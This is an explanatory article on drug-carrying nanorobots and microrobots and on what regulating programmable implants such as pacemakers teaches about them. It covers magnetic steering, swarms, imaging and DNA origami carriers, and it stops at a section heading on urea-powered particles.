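# Nanorobots for Drug Delivery and the Lessons of Regulating Programmable Implants

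## What drug-carrying nanorobots and programmable implants are

A medical nanorobot is a machine, usually less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, designed to move or act in a particular way inside the body. A microrobot is a larger version, from about a micrometre to a millimetre across. Researchers mostly want to use both to carry drugs, and almost all of them are still experimental. Programmable implants, such as pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, are older and far more common. They run on software that a clinician can read and change from outside the body, and regulators have decades of experience with their problems.

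Both technologies raise the question of what anyone can still do if a device malfunctions in the body. With a pacemaker, a clinician can read its memory, change its settings, install new software or, at some risk to the patient, remove it surgically. Some of these options are never available for an agent, meaning a nanorobot or microrobot that has been released into a patient. Which ones remain depends on how large the agent is, what drives it and where its instructions are stored.

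### Why send a drug to one place

A drug in the bloodstream goes nearly everywhere the blood goes. Many drugs also break down or leave the body quickly, as Soto, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Medical Micro/Nanorobots in Precision Medicine*, so doctors have to repeat high doses to get an effect, and these damage healthy tissue, such as the heart. A University of Oxford account of soft microrobots for the gut gives 0.7% as the typical share of an intravenous drug that reaches the target tissue. That number must vary enormously between drugs and tissues, but even at ten times that share, more than nine tenths of the dose would miss the target tissue.

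Some drugs can do serious harm outside the part of the body they are meant to treat. Doctors inject tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, to treat strokes, but *Magnetic microrobots for precision medicine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it brings a risk of bleeding throughout the body. Drugs meant for the brain may not reach it at all, because the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that shields the brain from germs, also keeps out many medicines. TechSpot's *A Caltech nanorobot got cancer drugs into mouse brains* (2026) describes an attempt to cross this barrier with "BrainBots", balloon-like particles that carry chemotherapy. In mice with brain cancer, the particles brought about five times as much of the drug into the brain when researchers activated them with light as they did without light.

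In local delivery, a concentrated dose does more harm than a dilute one if it is released in the wrong place. The review *Autonomous Microrobots for Spatiotemporally Active Therapeutic Delivery and Controlled Release* (2026) warns that a local change in the body's chemistry could trigger an excessive release, and it calls for such agents to be "controllable, reversible, and traceable". Reversibility seems the hardest of these to achieve, because nobody can retrieve a drug once it has left its carrier.

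### Size and source of motion

The BrainBots measure 250 nanometres and are nanorobots in the strict sense, but many objects called nanorobots are not. The 2026 review *Use of Micro/Nanorobots In Vivo for the Eradication of Bacterial Biofilm* uses "micro/nanorobots" for everything from about 300 nanometres to 300 micrometres, and news reports can be looser still. Specialists do not agree on usage either. Ceylan, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *How microrobots should be translated*, keep "microrobot" for things between one and 100 micrometres and call larger ones millirobots, while Li and colleagues use "microrobot" for things up to millimetres in size.

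Li and colleagues describe a biodegradable double helix 20 micrometres long and 6 wide, a magnetic helix of 135 micrometres, and a dissolvable capsule from ETH Zurich with a mean diameter of 1.69 millimetres. The capsule is nearly 7,000 times as wide as a BrainBot and has roughly 300 billion times the volume, so it seems odd to expect one set of safety rules to fit both.

A device's size largely determines what a doctor can do with it later. Ceylan and colleagues note that a clinician can follow a single millimetre-scale device on ordinary medical imaging and handle it as a separate tool, whereas micrometre-scale agents often work in swarms. The larger device can reach fewer places, however. They report that arteries and veins far from the heart are often one to four millimetres wide, while the smallest vessels in the lung are about two micrometres wide. A catheter cannot follow an agent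 into vessels that small.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots*, group agents by what makes them move. Some draw power from an external field (magnetic, electrical, ultrasound or light), and others use chemical fuel from their surroundings. Living cells and blood flow can also move them.

An external field gives an operator the most control. The 135-micrometre helix turns like a corkscrew in a rotating magnetic field, and in whole blood it advanced at half a millimetre per second against a current of 5.6 millimetres per second. The operator can stop the rotation at any moment by switching off the field, but the blood would then presumably carry the helix away about ten times faster than it had been advancing.

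Nanorobots powered by chemical reactions need almost no control by an operator. In 2015 researchers put zinc tubes into the stomachs of living mice, where acid reacted with the zinc and produced gas bubbles that pushed the tubes along. Other groups coat particles with enzymes that use glucose or urea from the body as fuel. The trade publication GEN reported that one such design shrank bladder tumours in mice by 90%. The particles bounced off the healthy bladder wall and sank into the spongier tumour without anyone aiming them. Chemically powered nanorobots stop moving when the fuel or the reacting material runs out.

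Biohybrid agents use a living cell for propulsion. Li and colleagues describe bacteria that carried drug-filled droplets into the oxygen-poor core of tumours, which the bacteria naturally seek out. Inhaled biohybrid microrobots stayed in the lungs of mice with pneumonia for more than five days, according to the 2026 review *Structural Evolution of Biomedical Microrobots*. No operator controls them for that whole time. The ETH capsule, by contrast, drifts with the blood and is only nudged by external magnets, according to the trade magazine Drug Discovery News.

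Soto and colleagues sensibly recommend local power for jobs where autonomy is useful and precision is not critical, and outside power for jobs where control is essential. But a single agent can get its motion and its commands from different sources. A BrainBot reaches the head in the bloodstream. Near-infrared light through the skull then heats it and drives it towards the vessel wall, where strands of DNA on its surface bind to the barrier cells, and those cells carry it across. The operator controls only the light. Unlit particles still delivered about a fifth as much drug, so switching off the light would reduce delivery but not stop it.

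### Where the program sits

People call both pacemakers and nanorobots "programmable", but mean different things by it. The instructions can be in software on a machine outside the patient, in firmware (the stored software that runs a device's hardware) inside the device, or in the material the device is made of.

Magnetic agents mostly depend on equipment outside the patient. Ceylan and colleagues count the field source, the imaging, the retrieval tools and the control software as parts of the robot, because a hospital cannot use the small body without them. According to *Deployment and clearance of microrobots for localized therapy* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), in practice X-ray, ultrasound or magnetic resonance images show where the agent is, and software outside the patient adjusts the field to correct its course. The paper states at one point that microrobots have onboard sensors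 and can operate autonomously, but it also describes agents that sense their surroundings for themselves as an emerging alternative. An engineer can rewrite the outside software without touching the patient, though this does not help with an agent that has already drifted out of reach.

A pacemaker stores its instructions in firmware. To allow remote changes to them, a device needs a processor, memory, a power supply and a receiver. None of the nanometre- and micrometre-scale agents above has these, so they cannot receive software updates.

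Such agents instead have shape, magnetisation and chemistry. Soto and colleagues define a micro/nanorobot partly by its "preprogrammed task", and the programming is done in the laboratory. In one of their examples, a segment of charged plastic holds an antiseptic dye at neutral acidity (pH 7) and releases it at pH 4. The plastic's response to acidity serves as the program, so nobody sends a command. Ceylan and colleagues call this physical intelligence and point out that the same few materials determine how the agent moves, how well it shows up on a scan and how fast it degrades, so a small change to one property often forces a redesign of the whole. The makers can correct a mistake in the next batch, but not in agents a patient has already received.

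Some agents can be removed from the body. The Oxford account describes a test in a model of a pig's intestine in which the drug-bearing gel dissolved and the team then drew the magnetic parts back out through the catheter that had delivered them. Where retrieval is impractical, designers use materials that break down. Sarabi, Karagoz and colleagues (2023) note in *3D-Printed Microrobots* that biodegradable agents spare the patient a second procedure. However, an agent's chemistry determines how fast it breaks down, and a doctor who needs it gone sooner may have no way to speed that up.

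### Three programmable devices

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly. Most models have a battery and circuit in a sealed metal case under the skin near the collarbone, with one or more wires, called leads, running through a vein into the heart. Newer leadless models sit entirely inside the heart. Electrodes pick up the small voltage of each natural beat. If a clinician sets the minimum rate to 60 beats a minute, the firmware starts a one-second timer at every beat. A natural beat within that second resets the timer; if none comes, the device sends a small pulse that makes the heart muscle contract. The clinician uses a dedicated computer, called a programmer, to read or change settings such as the minimum rate, the strength of the pulse and the sensitivity to natural beats. The programmer communicates with the pacemaker by short-range radio or through a wand on the chest, and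 also shows the state of the battery and leads and a record of past rhythms.

An implanted defibrillator looks much like a pacemaker and usually works as one too, but its main purpose is to stop a sudden, dangerously fast heart rhythm. The firmware measures the time between beats and compares it with limits the clinician has set; many models also check the shape of the electrical signal. If the rhythm is fast but regular, the device can fire a short burst of pacing pulses, which often stops it painlessly. If that fails, or if the rhythm is chaotic and the heart has stopped pumping, the device charges for several seconds and delivers a shock of up to about 40 joules. The clinician reads and adjusts it with the same sort of programmer used for a pacemaker, but has less room for error. The device may shock a conscious patient who is only exercising if the limit is too low, or miss a lethal rhythm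 if it is too high.

An insulin pump delivers insulin through a fine tube under the skin of a person with diabetes, in a slow background flow with extra doses at meals. The simplest pumps measure nothing about the patient. Newer systems add a glucose sensor, which takes a reading every few minutes, and an algorithm that raises or lowers the flow in response. These systems use closed-loop control, meaning they measure the patient and adjust their own action without waiting for a person, although most still require users to enter their meals. Patients change many settings themselves. The clinician usually reviews the pump's stored data on a computer and adjusts the background rate and the formulas that turn food and glucose readings into doses.

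Nearly all patients who use an insulin pump wear it on a belt or stuck to the skin rather than having it implanted, so they can take it off if they distrust it. Manufacturers have made fully implanted pumps, but few patients have ever had one. The record of insulin pumps is therefore good evidence about software and automatic dosing, but it provides no evidence about removing an implanted device.

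### The basic regulatory terms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk into Classes I, II and III. Class III covers most devices that sustain life or whose failure could cause serious harm, including pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Most insulin pumps are in Class II, though the FDA has put some automated systems in Class III. The European Union also sorts devices by risk, into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III.

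A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, in which the manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The 510(k) and De Novo routes are less demanding. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a trial. De Novo is for new kinds of device that have no such equivalent but do not pose the highest risk. Ceylan and colleagues expect most first-generation microrobots to go through Class III, since few devices on the market are similar enough to count as equivalents. Some will count as combination products, which join a drug and a device.

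Regulators continue to monitor a product after approving it. Postmarket surveillance is the collection of evidence on failures and injuries once a product is in use, and it may lead to a recall. In US device law, a recall is either a correction or a removal of a faulty product, so a software fix for a pacemaker can be a recall even though the pacemaker stays in the patient's chest. The FDA grades recalls from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, which is the reverse of its device classes, where Class III carries the highest risk.

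### How far human testing has come

In February 2026 Ceylan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown human data for a milli- or microrobot, although people have swallowed larger robots. They mention NaviCam, a magnetically steered camera capsule that the FDA authorized through the De Novo route in 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that PillBot, another swallowable camera, was in human trials. These pill-sized devices are used to look at the gut and are then excreted, so they provide little evidence about how a drug carrier would work in an artery.

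Nothing from later in 2026 seems to overturn the February statement. The May review *Embodied Cross-Domain Intelligence in Biomedical Microrobots* treats first-in-human use as a future step. In August, Euronews' *This tiny robot could help deliver drugs, dissolve blood clots* (2026) reported that a robot had caught cancer cells in samples from 23 liver cancer patients, but it never entered their bodies. Animal tests of tumbling robots followed in November, and the headline of Atkinson (2026), *Scientists invent tiny robots that may dissolve blood clots 10 times faster*, compares them with medicines alone. The BrainBots, also reported that month, have worked only in mice and have no date for a human trial. Li and colleagues, also writing in November, cite navigation in the brain vessels of live pigs as the clinically oriented milestone. Among the unsolved problems, they list the long-term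 toxicity of nickel and neodymium and the difficulty of tracking micrometre-sized agents deep in the body.

Company forecasts deserve some suspicion. Dawn's *California start-up sends tiny robots on voyage into brains* (2022) reported that Bionaut Labs, which steers small devices through the brain with magnets, planned its first human trials within two years. In April 2025 the company was still working towards them, according to R&D World. The French-founded company Robeauté, whose brain device is one to two millimetres wide and advances about three millimetres a minute, told investors and the press to expect a first trial in 2026. It is unclear whether Robeauté has treated a patient yet.

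## Steering an agent with magnetic fields

Magnetic fields move several of the agents closest to human use, including the ETH Zurich capsule. Low-frequency fields pass through tissue almost unchanged, as Li and colleagues point out, so they can reach an agent deep in the body without heating the tissue much. The agent needs only some magnetic material. How firmly an operator can control it depends largely on how much of that material it contains, and therefore on its size.

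### Pulling and turning

A magnetic field can pull an object or turn it. It pulls only if it is stronger in one place than in another:

F = (m·∇)B

Here F is the force, B is the magnetic field in tesla, and m is the object's magnetic moment, meaning its strength and direction as a magnet. The symbol ∇ means change over distance, so the pull depends on the field gradient, in tesla per metre. In a perfectly uniform field, the forces on the object's two poles are equal and opposite, so it stays where it is however strong the field is.

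Turning needs no gradient:

τ = m × B

The torque τ is largest when the object lies at right angles to the field and drops to zero when the two line up, as with a compass needle. If the field keeps rotating, the object keeps turning to follow it. *Macrophage-Based Microrobots for Anticancer Therapy*, a review of robots built from immune cells, gives the magnetic moment in both formulas as volume times magnetisation. A bead half as wide therefore experiences an eighth of the pull and torque.

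Li and colleagues describe an early test of magnetic pulling, from 2013, that used a tube 1.8 millimetres long and 0.285 millimetres wide. Eight coils produced a field of 20 millitesla and a gradient of 0.5 tesla per metre, which moved the tube up to 3.2 millimetres through the jelly of a pig's eye. With eight coils, software can set all three components of the field at a point and all five independent components of its gradient.

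No arrangement of fixed magnets can hold an ordinary magnetic object still in the middle of a fluid. This follows from a theorem that Samuel Earnshaw proved in the nineteenth century. If the field isn't adjusted, the object drifts towards the stronger field until it meets a wall. To keep it anywhere else, the software has to track its position and adjust the coils continually.

In a rotating field, a helix screws itself forward, a ball rolls along a surface, and a longer body tumbles end over end. Ju and colleagues trace the magnetic helix back to a millimetre-scale prototype of 1996. By 2009 researchers had one with a tail 38 micrometres long, which swam at 1.2 micrometres per second in a field turning about once a second. The 135-micrometre helix that swam upstream in blood is far faster, at about 3 millimetres per second in still water. The blood flowed at almost twice that speed, so the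 helix presumably kept close to the wall of the channel, where the flow is slower.

Rolling and tumbling require a surface to push against. Li and colleagues cite a ball 7.8 micrometres wide that rolled along glass at up to 600 micrometres per second in a field rotating 200 to 220 times a second. Without slipping, it would have rolled more than eight times as fast. Li and colleagues warn that tumblers, such as the clot-dissolving robots in Atkinson's report, lose traction on very slippery surfaces.

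An operator can speed up a rotating agent by turning the field faster, but only up to a limit called the step-out frequency. Drag from the fluid grows with the rate of rotation, and above this frequency the magnetic torque is too weak to keep the agent in step with the field. The agent then slows down or merely wobbles. The 20-micrometre double helix swam at 3.4 micrometres per second in a field turning five times a second, and its step-out frequency was about six turns a second. Turning the field a quarter faster would have greatly reduced the helix's movement. A stronger field or a more magnetic agent raises the limit.

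### Why control weakens with size

For a small sphere, two forces determine the speed at which a gradient can pull it through a fluid. The magnetic pull is (4/3)πr³·M·∇B, where r is the radius and M the magnetisation. The drag is 6πηrv, where η is the fluid's viscosity and v the speed. The sphere accelerates almost instantly until the two are equal, and then

v = (2/9)·M·r²·∇B/η

The magnetic pull on a bead grows with the cube of its radius, but drag grows only in proportion to the radius, so the bead's speed grows with the square of the radius. A bead one tenth as wide moves one hundredth as fast.

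The table below assumes a magnetisation of 10⁵ amperes per metre, a gradient of 1 tesla per metre and a viscosity of 3.5 millipascal-seconds, roughly that of blood. The third column gives the typical distance that random molecular collisions move the bead along any one axis in a second.

| Radius of bead | Speed from magnetic pull | Random movement in one second | Time for the pull to move it 1 mm |
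|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 630 µm/s | 0.1 µm | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 µm | 6 µm/s | 0.4 µm | 2.6 minutes |
| 100 nm | 0.06 µm/s | 1 µm | 4.4 hours |

Blood flows slowest in the capillaries, the narrowest vessels, at very roughly half a millimetre to a millimetre per second. This is about a hundred times as fast as the magnet can pull the bead of one micrometre radius, and around ten thousand times as fast as it can pull the 100-nanometre one. Random motion also carries the smaller bead about 18 times as far in a second as the magnet does. Random steps partly cancel out while the pull adds up, so after about five minutes the magnet would have moved the bead farther than random motion had, but flowing blood would carry the bead away long before then.

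Rotation works better for small agents. Both the torque and the fluid's resistance to rotation grow with the cube of the radius, so a small bead can spin as fast as a large one of the same material. The small bead travels less far with each turn, so its speed falls, but only in proportion to its radius. This is probably why designers of micrometre-sized agents often choose corkscrews and rollers. Li and colleagues also rate rotation as a much more efficient way to move at that scale.

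A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner already has coils that produce gradients, so some researchers have tried to steer with it. *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt in the arteries of the liver. The beads were 60% iron oxide by mass, which implies a magnetisation of about 1.2 × 10⁵ amperes per metre, close to the value used for the table. But a hospital scanner's gradient is typically only about 0.04 tesla per metre, and at that strength the magnetic pull on such a bead would be about a quarter of its weight in blood. The researchers therefore used software to calculate how to position the patient so that gravity would help, and a balloon catheter to cut the flow in the artery from 3.3 to 0.7 millilitres per second. Between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many beads reached the intended lobe as in the control group, though the magnet accounted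 for only part of this gain. In simulations based on 19 patients with liver cancer, the method could target 25 of 32 tumour nodules.

This arithmetic does not apply to a millimetre-sized capsule in an artery, because the drag formula holds only for small, slow objects, for which the fluid's viscosity matters far more than its inertia. With the values in the table, the formula would give the ETH capsule a speed of about 4.5 metres per second, roughly 20 times the fastest current the real capsule has moved against. At that size and speed, the fluid's inertia becomes important and drag rises more nearly with the square of the speed, so researchers have to measure the capsule's performance.

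### The ETH Zurich capsule

*Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, 2025) describes the capsule and the coils and catheter that make it usable. The preprint appeared in January 2025, and *Science* published the work that November.

The 1.69-millimetre capsule is a gelatin sphere that holds the drug, iron oxide nanoparticles to make it magnetic, and tantalum nanoparticles to make it visible on X-rays. More of any one ingredient leaves less room for the others. In the University of Würzburg's *Microrobot Delivers Drugs Directly to Their Site of Action* (2025), Fabian Landers says the main difficulty is making a capsule small enough for the brain's narrow vessels but still strongly magnetic. The team loaded capsules with the clot-dissolving drug tPA, with an antibiotic and with a tumour drug. At the target, a separate high-frequency field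 heats the capsule until it dissolves.

Two clinical electromagnets, of a type called Navion, steer the agent. Li and colleagues report that the magnets produce a gradient of up to 1 tesla per metre at a field of 30 millitesla, within a cube 20 centimetres on each side, which is just large enough for an adult head. Building a similar system for the chest or abdomen would be harder because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance, as Landers and colleagues note, and its gradient falls with the fourth power. Doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field and a sixteenth of the gradient. Tissue has little effect on this loss, which would be just as great across 20 centimetres of air, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to deep tissue.

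Results in small animals are hard to translate to people because magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance. A magnet that works one centimetre from its target in a mouse may have to work at ten centimetres in a person. For a small magnet, that increase in distance would reduce the field to a thousandth and the gradient to a ten-thousandth. Engineers can compensate with bigger magnets and more power, up to a point.

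A custom-built catheter carries the capsule into the vessel and releases it. The operator can then move it in three ways, which suit different speeds of flow.

In slow or still fluid, a rotating field rolls the capsule along the vessel wall. Liu and colleagues report a top speed of 0.37 centimetres per second. At that speed, the capsule would travel ten centimetres in about half a minute, and an operator could follow it on a screen and correct mistakes.

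A magnetic field gradient pulled the capsule upstream in flows of up to 21.2 centimetres per second. The operator could therefore hold the capsule in place or bring it back, provided the flow stayed below that limit.

In faster arteries, the blood carries the capsule and the gradient only nudges it to one side, so that it enters the right branch at the next junction. When the team tested this in a Y-shaped model, up to 95% of the capsules took the intended branch at a flow of 84 centimetres per second, according to Liu and colleagues. The success rate fell with faster flow and rose with a stronger gradient. Li and colleagues say the gradient went up to 0.45 tesla per metre in these tests. The coils can produce more than twice that, so there may be some room for improvement.

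Despite that success rate, the operator has limited control over the capsule in a fast artery. At 84 centimetres per second, the capsule would cross the whole 20-centimetre workspace in about a quarter of a second. Nobody can react to an image that quickly, so the gradient has to be set before the capsule reaches the junction. The blood also flows four times as fast as the strongest current the magnets could pull the capsule against, so if the capsule takes the wrong branch, the operator cannot stop it or bring it back until it reaches slower blood.

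A route to a clot usually includes several junctions. If the chance of success is 95% at each and the errors are independent, a capsule gets through three in a row about 86% of the time (0.95³). The true success rate at each junction is quite uncertain, because the preprint reports only 18 or 19 capsules for each test condition. One miss in 19 gives a rate of about 95%, but is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%. At 74%, only 41% of capsules would get through three junctions.

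The errors may well not be independent, since a misjudged blood speed or a badly aligned image could spoil every turn on the route. On the other hand, blood usually slows down as arteries divide, and slower flow made steering easier in the model, so the later turns could be safer. The obvious remedy is to have the agent make fewer turns. Wang and colleagues describe a trend towards using ordinary clinical tools to bring microrobots close to the target, so that they only have to travel the last stretch themselves. A catheter that got past two of the three junctions would bring the success rate back to 95%.

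### From models to animals

All the navigation tests in the preprint's vessel models used water, which is about a third as viscous as blood and does not clot. The lower viscosity probably matters little for a capsule in fast flow, where inertia accounts for most of the drag, but it would matter a good deal for anything a few micrometres across.

The preprint reports only tracking in pigs, where the team released capsules and followed them under fluoroscopy, which is live X-ray imaging. In sheep, it reports that an operator steered a capsule through the fluid-filled spaces of the brain to the fourth ventricle, near the brainstem, and back. Doing this in a large living animal is impressive, but the fluid in those spaces moves gently compared with blood in an artery.

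Li and colleagues say that in the published version the team also navigated in the brain vessels of live pigs, and Liu and colleagues say it achieved navigation, positioning and drug release in large animals. The team may have added pig experiments in the ten months between the two versions. Even if it did, the 95% success rate comes from tests in water in a model junction, so quoting it as the success rate in a living brain would be a mistake. The University of Würzburg, whose researchers worked on the drug loading, called human trials the next goal.

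Other groups have steered larger devices in smaller animals. *Physiologically Adaptive Soft Millirobot for Atraumatic, Image-Guided Endovascular Therapy*, from November 2025, reports a soft robot that moved forwards and backwards along the main vein of live rats under fluoroscopy. In one rat, the cells lining the vein were still intact after five round trips. In two others, the robot left a test dye along a 30-millimetre stretch of the vein.

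However, a vein is an easier place for such a test than an artery. *Non-survival rat endovascular testbed for early-stage evaluation of untethered magnetic microrobots*, an April 2026 protocol that uses the same vein, acknowledges that it does not reproduce the strong pulses of human arteries. It does reproduce some of the vessel's movement, since the vein lies close to the heart. The protocol presents the rat as a step between laboratory models and large animals, which seems the right way to read the soft robot's results too.

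*Synthetic X‑ray‑driven tracking and control of miniature medical devices*, from February 2026, reports tests in animal arteries. In a rabbit's leg, a rotating permanent magnet drove a soft device into two branches and moved it in both directions. In a rat, the researchers released the device into the abdominal aorta, where blood carried it towards a fork. The flow and magnetic guidance together took it into the fork, and the rotating magnet then drove it to the target. The ETH system works in much the same way, using blood flow for transport and magnetic fields for steering.

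Some of the newest designs have not been tested in animals. *Magnetically-guided, stimuli-responsive microdevices for endovascular therapy*, from January 2026, describes devices for small, distant blood vessels. The paper lists among its limitations sample sizes of three, artificial blood that could not clot properly, and a lack of feedback control. The devices would also need a catheter to bring them near the target, and the paper's open safety questions include breakage and the long-term fate of the magnet.

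### One field for many agents

A dose of drug may need thousands or millions of small agents, and the coils cannot steer them individually because the field varies smoothly across the workspace, so neighbouring agents receive nearly the same command. The agents also exert magnetic forces on each other. ICT Health's *Magnetic microrobot safely delivers medicines to the right place* (2025) describes one-millimetre robots that attracted each other, so researchers needed a special system to control them independently.

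Designers can partly get around this by making agents respond differently to the same field. Li and colleagues describe a robot for treating stomach ulcers that consists of several magnetic layers. A gradient pulls the whole stack to the first ulcer, where the bottom layer sticks to the tissue more strongly than to the layer above it. The operator then changes the direction of the field, which twists the rest of the stack free, and moves it to the next ulcer. The layers separate one at a time, although all are exposed to the same field, because only one is touching the tissue.

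Steering a swarm is more common than steering individual agents. Magnetised particles attract each other end to end and form chains. A rotating field turns the chains, which stir the fluid around them, and the swirling can gather more particles into a dense cluster that moves as a unit. Another method, which Li and colleagues also describe, is to switch coils on in sequence. This moves the point where the field draws particles together, and the cluster moves with it.

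Forming a swarm partly overcomes the weak magnetic pull on small particles. Liu and colleagues report an experiment with particles 199 nanometres wide, about the size of the smallest bead in the table. A gradient of 1 tesla per metre would pull one such bead at about 0.06 micrometres per second. In an alternating field of 24 hertz, the particles gathered within six seconds into a vortex about 0.2 millimetres across, which moved by a different mechanism at up to 44.7 micrometres per second, some 700 times as fast. The researchers steered these swarms through spinal fluid to treat mice with injured spinal cords, and all the treated mice survived the 15 days of the study. They have also built a version for non-human primates, with a robotic arm to move the magnet. Spinal fluid is fairly calm, but a vortex moving at 45 micrometres per second would make no progress against the flow of blood, even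 in a capillary.

The bladder is another place with little flow. *Photothermal Amplification via Nanorobotic Swarming Dynamics*, from June 2026, describes how researchers injected nanoparticles into a rat's bladder and gathered them into a swarm with a rotating field. Under ultrasound, they steered the swarm along the curved wall to a target and back to its starting point, and it stayed together throughout. Physics World reports that the soft microrobots from the pig-intestine test made a similar return trip in a 3D-printed model of human cartilage, where an oscillating field joined them into a chain. Both results suggest that an operator can recall a swarm from a closed space with little flow. Neither is much evidence that this would work in the bloodstream, where the flow could sweep stragglers away.

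Gathering agents in blood vessels can itself be dangerous. *Multiplexed optoacoustic tracking and magnetic actuation of labeled blood cells*, also from June 2026, describes doing this deliberately to model stroke. Researchers attached magnetic particles to red blood cells, injected the cells into mice and held a magnet near one of the main arteries of the brain. The cells piled up in small vessels and blocked them, and part of the brain tissue on that side died. The vessels reopened when the researchers removed the magnet, though presumably too late to save that tissue. Neither the cells nor the magnet alone did detectable harm, so a safety test that examined them separately would have missed the danger.

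### Finding the agent on a scan

An operator has to see an agent to correct its course. Operators can follow the ETH capsule under fluoroscopy because it is large enough and contains enough tantalum. A single one-micrometre agent is far smaller than the finest detail on an ordinary X-ray image, so an operator would see only a cluster of agents.

Liu and colleagues find no single imaging method that meets all the clinical needs:

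- X-rays show movement in real time, but expose the patient to radiation and have limited resolution.
- Ultrasound is safe, though it is hard to tell agents apart from the surrounding tissue.
- MRI shows soft tissue well and at any depth, but is too slow for live tracking.
- Fluorescence, which makes the agents glow, is sharp and sensitive but works only near the surface.

They have higher hopes for magnetic particle imaging, a newer technique that detects the magnetic particles themselves and can measure how many there are. It is also hard to make any scanner work next to strong steering magnets.

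Animal experiments can avoid these limits in ways that hospitals could not. *CD5+ dendritic cell robots mediated in situ immunocyte activation*, from August 2026, used a 15-millitesla field to gather magnetic immune cells into bands along the vessel walls of mice with tumours. To watch this through a microscope, the researchers first had to make the animals' abdomens more transparent with a solution of tartrazine, a yellow dye. The result is good evidence that the cells gathered as intended, but it offers no way to check whether they would do the same in a patient.

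Software can partly compensate for poor images. In the rat experiment with X-rays, the tracking algorithm located the device even though the resolution was low and the spine constantly blocked part of the view. Liu and colleagues recommend combining live images with a three-dimensional map of the patient's vessels from an earlier MRI scan, so that the software can plan a route and correct it on the way. Automatic correction would help most in arteries with fast blood flow, where people are too slow to react. In April 2026, *Robust Autonomous Control of a Magnetic Millirobot in In Vitro Cardiac Flow* applied this approach to a laboratory model of blood flow in the heart.

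## Agents whose behaviour is built into their material

No operator can see or steer a single particle a few hundred nanometres wide in flowing blood. Designers instead make the particle from materials that react to a particular condition, called the trigger, by releasing the drug or setting the particle moving. The trigger may be a condition in the body, such as acidity or the presence of an enzyme, or something a doctor applies from outside, such as light.

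### Triggers in the body's chemistry

An acid trigger often relies on a polymer whose side groups pick up hydrogen ions in acidic surroundings. The groups become positively charged and repel each other, the polymer swells with water, and the drug seeps out through the wider mesh. Some heat-responsive gels instead shrink above a certain temperature and squeeze the drug out. For an enzyme trigger, chemists lock the drug into a material that the enzyme can cut. *Smart microdevices for biomedical drug delivery* (Datta, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) lists a microrobot of this kind that releases the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin when it meets MMP2 and MMP9, two enzymes that many tumours produce in excess.

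These reactions differ greatly in speed. In the same review, a heat-sensitive microrobot responds within seconds to minutes, while an acid-sensitive device for infected bone releases its antibiotic over 12 hours. A slow reaction may suit an agent that stays in one place, but it would be useless in an artery, where blood would carry the agent past its target in a moment.

Datta and colleagues consider the body's own signals safer triggers than outside ones such as light or magnetic fields, largely because foreign materials can break down into toxic products, build up in the liver and provoke immune reactions. But an acid-sensitive polymer is a foreign material too, so this seems a weak reason to prefer one kind of trigger over the other. An outside trigger also has the advantage that a doctor can decide not to use it.

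### DNA containers with locks

The best-known agent with a built-in trigger is a DNA barrel that Douglas, Bachelet and Church (2012) described in *A Logic-Gated Nanorobot for Targeted Transport of Molecular Payloads*. It is 35 nanometres wide and 45 long. They made it by mixing one long DNA strand of 7,308 bases with 196 short ones, heating the mixture and letting it cool slowly. The short strands stick to chosen stretches of the long one and pull it into shape, a method called DNA origami. The barrel has two halves, with hinges at the back and two locks at the front.

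Each lock contains an aptamer, a short DNA strand that folds around one particular molecule and binds to it. The barrel opens in four steps:

1. While the barrel is closed, the aptamer on one half is paired with a partly matching strand on the other half.
2. When the barrel touches a cell with the right molecule on its surface, the aptamer binds to that molecule and separates from its partner.
3. If the second lock has also come apart, nothing holds the two halves together, and the barrel springs open.
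4. The payload, which stays attached to the inside of the barrel, is now exposed and can bind to the cell.

If each lock has a different aptamer, the barrel opens only when both target molecules are present, an arrangement engineers call an AND gate. Douglas and colleagues tested six pairings of three aptamers on six lines of cancer cells. One lymphoma line opened none of the barrels, and one leukaemia line opened all of them. In a mixture of leukaemia cells and healthy human white blood cells, the payload bound wrongly to 0.6% of the cells sampled. Barrels carrying suitable antibody fragments also stopped leukaemia cells from growing. These tests took place in laboratory dishes, which don't break down or filter out the barrels as a living body would.

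The length of the lock determines how sensitive the barrel is. A lock of 23 base pairs opened when the target molecule was present at 10 picomolar, but locks of 30 or more needed 100 times that concentration. Shorter locks opened faster but also opened more often with no target present. A clinician faces a similar trade-off when setting a pacemaker's sensitivity to natural heartbeats, but can adjust the setting for each patient and change it later, whereas the length of a DNA lock is fixed when the barrel is made.

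Six years later, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *A DNA nanorobot functions as a cancer therapeutic*, tested a rolled-up sheet of DNA in living animals. The sheet carried thrombin, the enzyme that makes blood clot, inside it. Loose thrombin in the bloodstream would endanger the heart and brain (*Recent advances in smart nanoplatforms for tumor non-interventional embolization therapy*). The sheet has aptamers for nucleolin, a protein on the cells that line a tumour's blood vessels. When the aptamers bind to nucleolin, the sheet opens and exposes the thrombin, a clot forms, and the tumour loses its blood supply.

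The device killed tumour tissue and slowed tumour growth when injected into the bloodstream of mice with tumours. Li, Jiang and colleagues also found it safe in mice and miniature pigs, with no immune reaction. However, the same protein, nucleolin, both anchors the device and opens it, so no second condition protects a healthy vessel with enough nucleolin on its surface.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Sciences named the cost of DNA and the difficulty of making pure batches as obstacles to human use. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Micro/Nanorobot*, noted that DNA origami carriers cannot move on their own and depend on the blood to carry them to the target. Nanowerk (2026) reported on a newer DNA carrier for brain tumours that releases doxorubicin in acid. It described the challenge as keeping such structures intact in the bloodstream while having them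 come apart at the target, which is much the same trade-off that lock length posed for the barrel fourteen years earlier.

### Particles that run on urea

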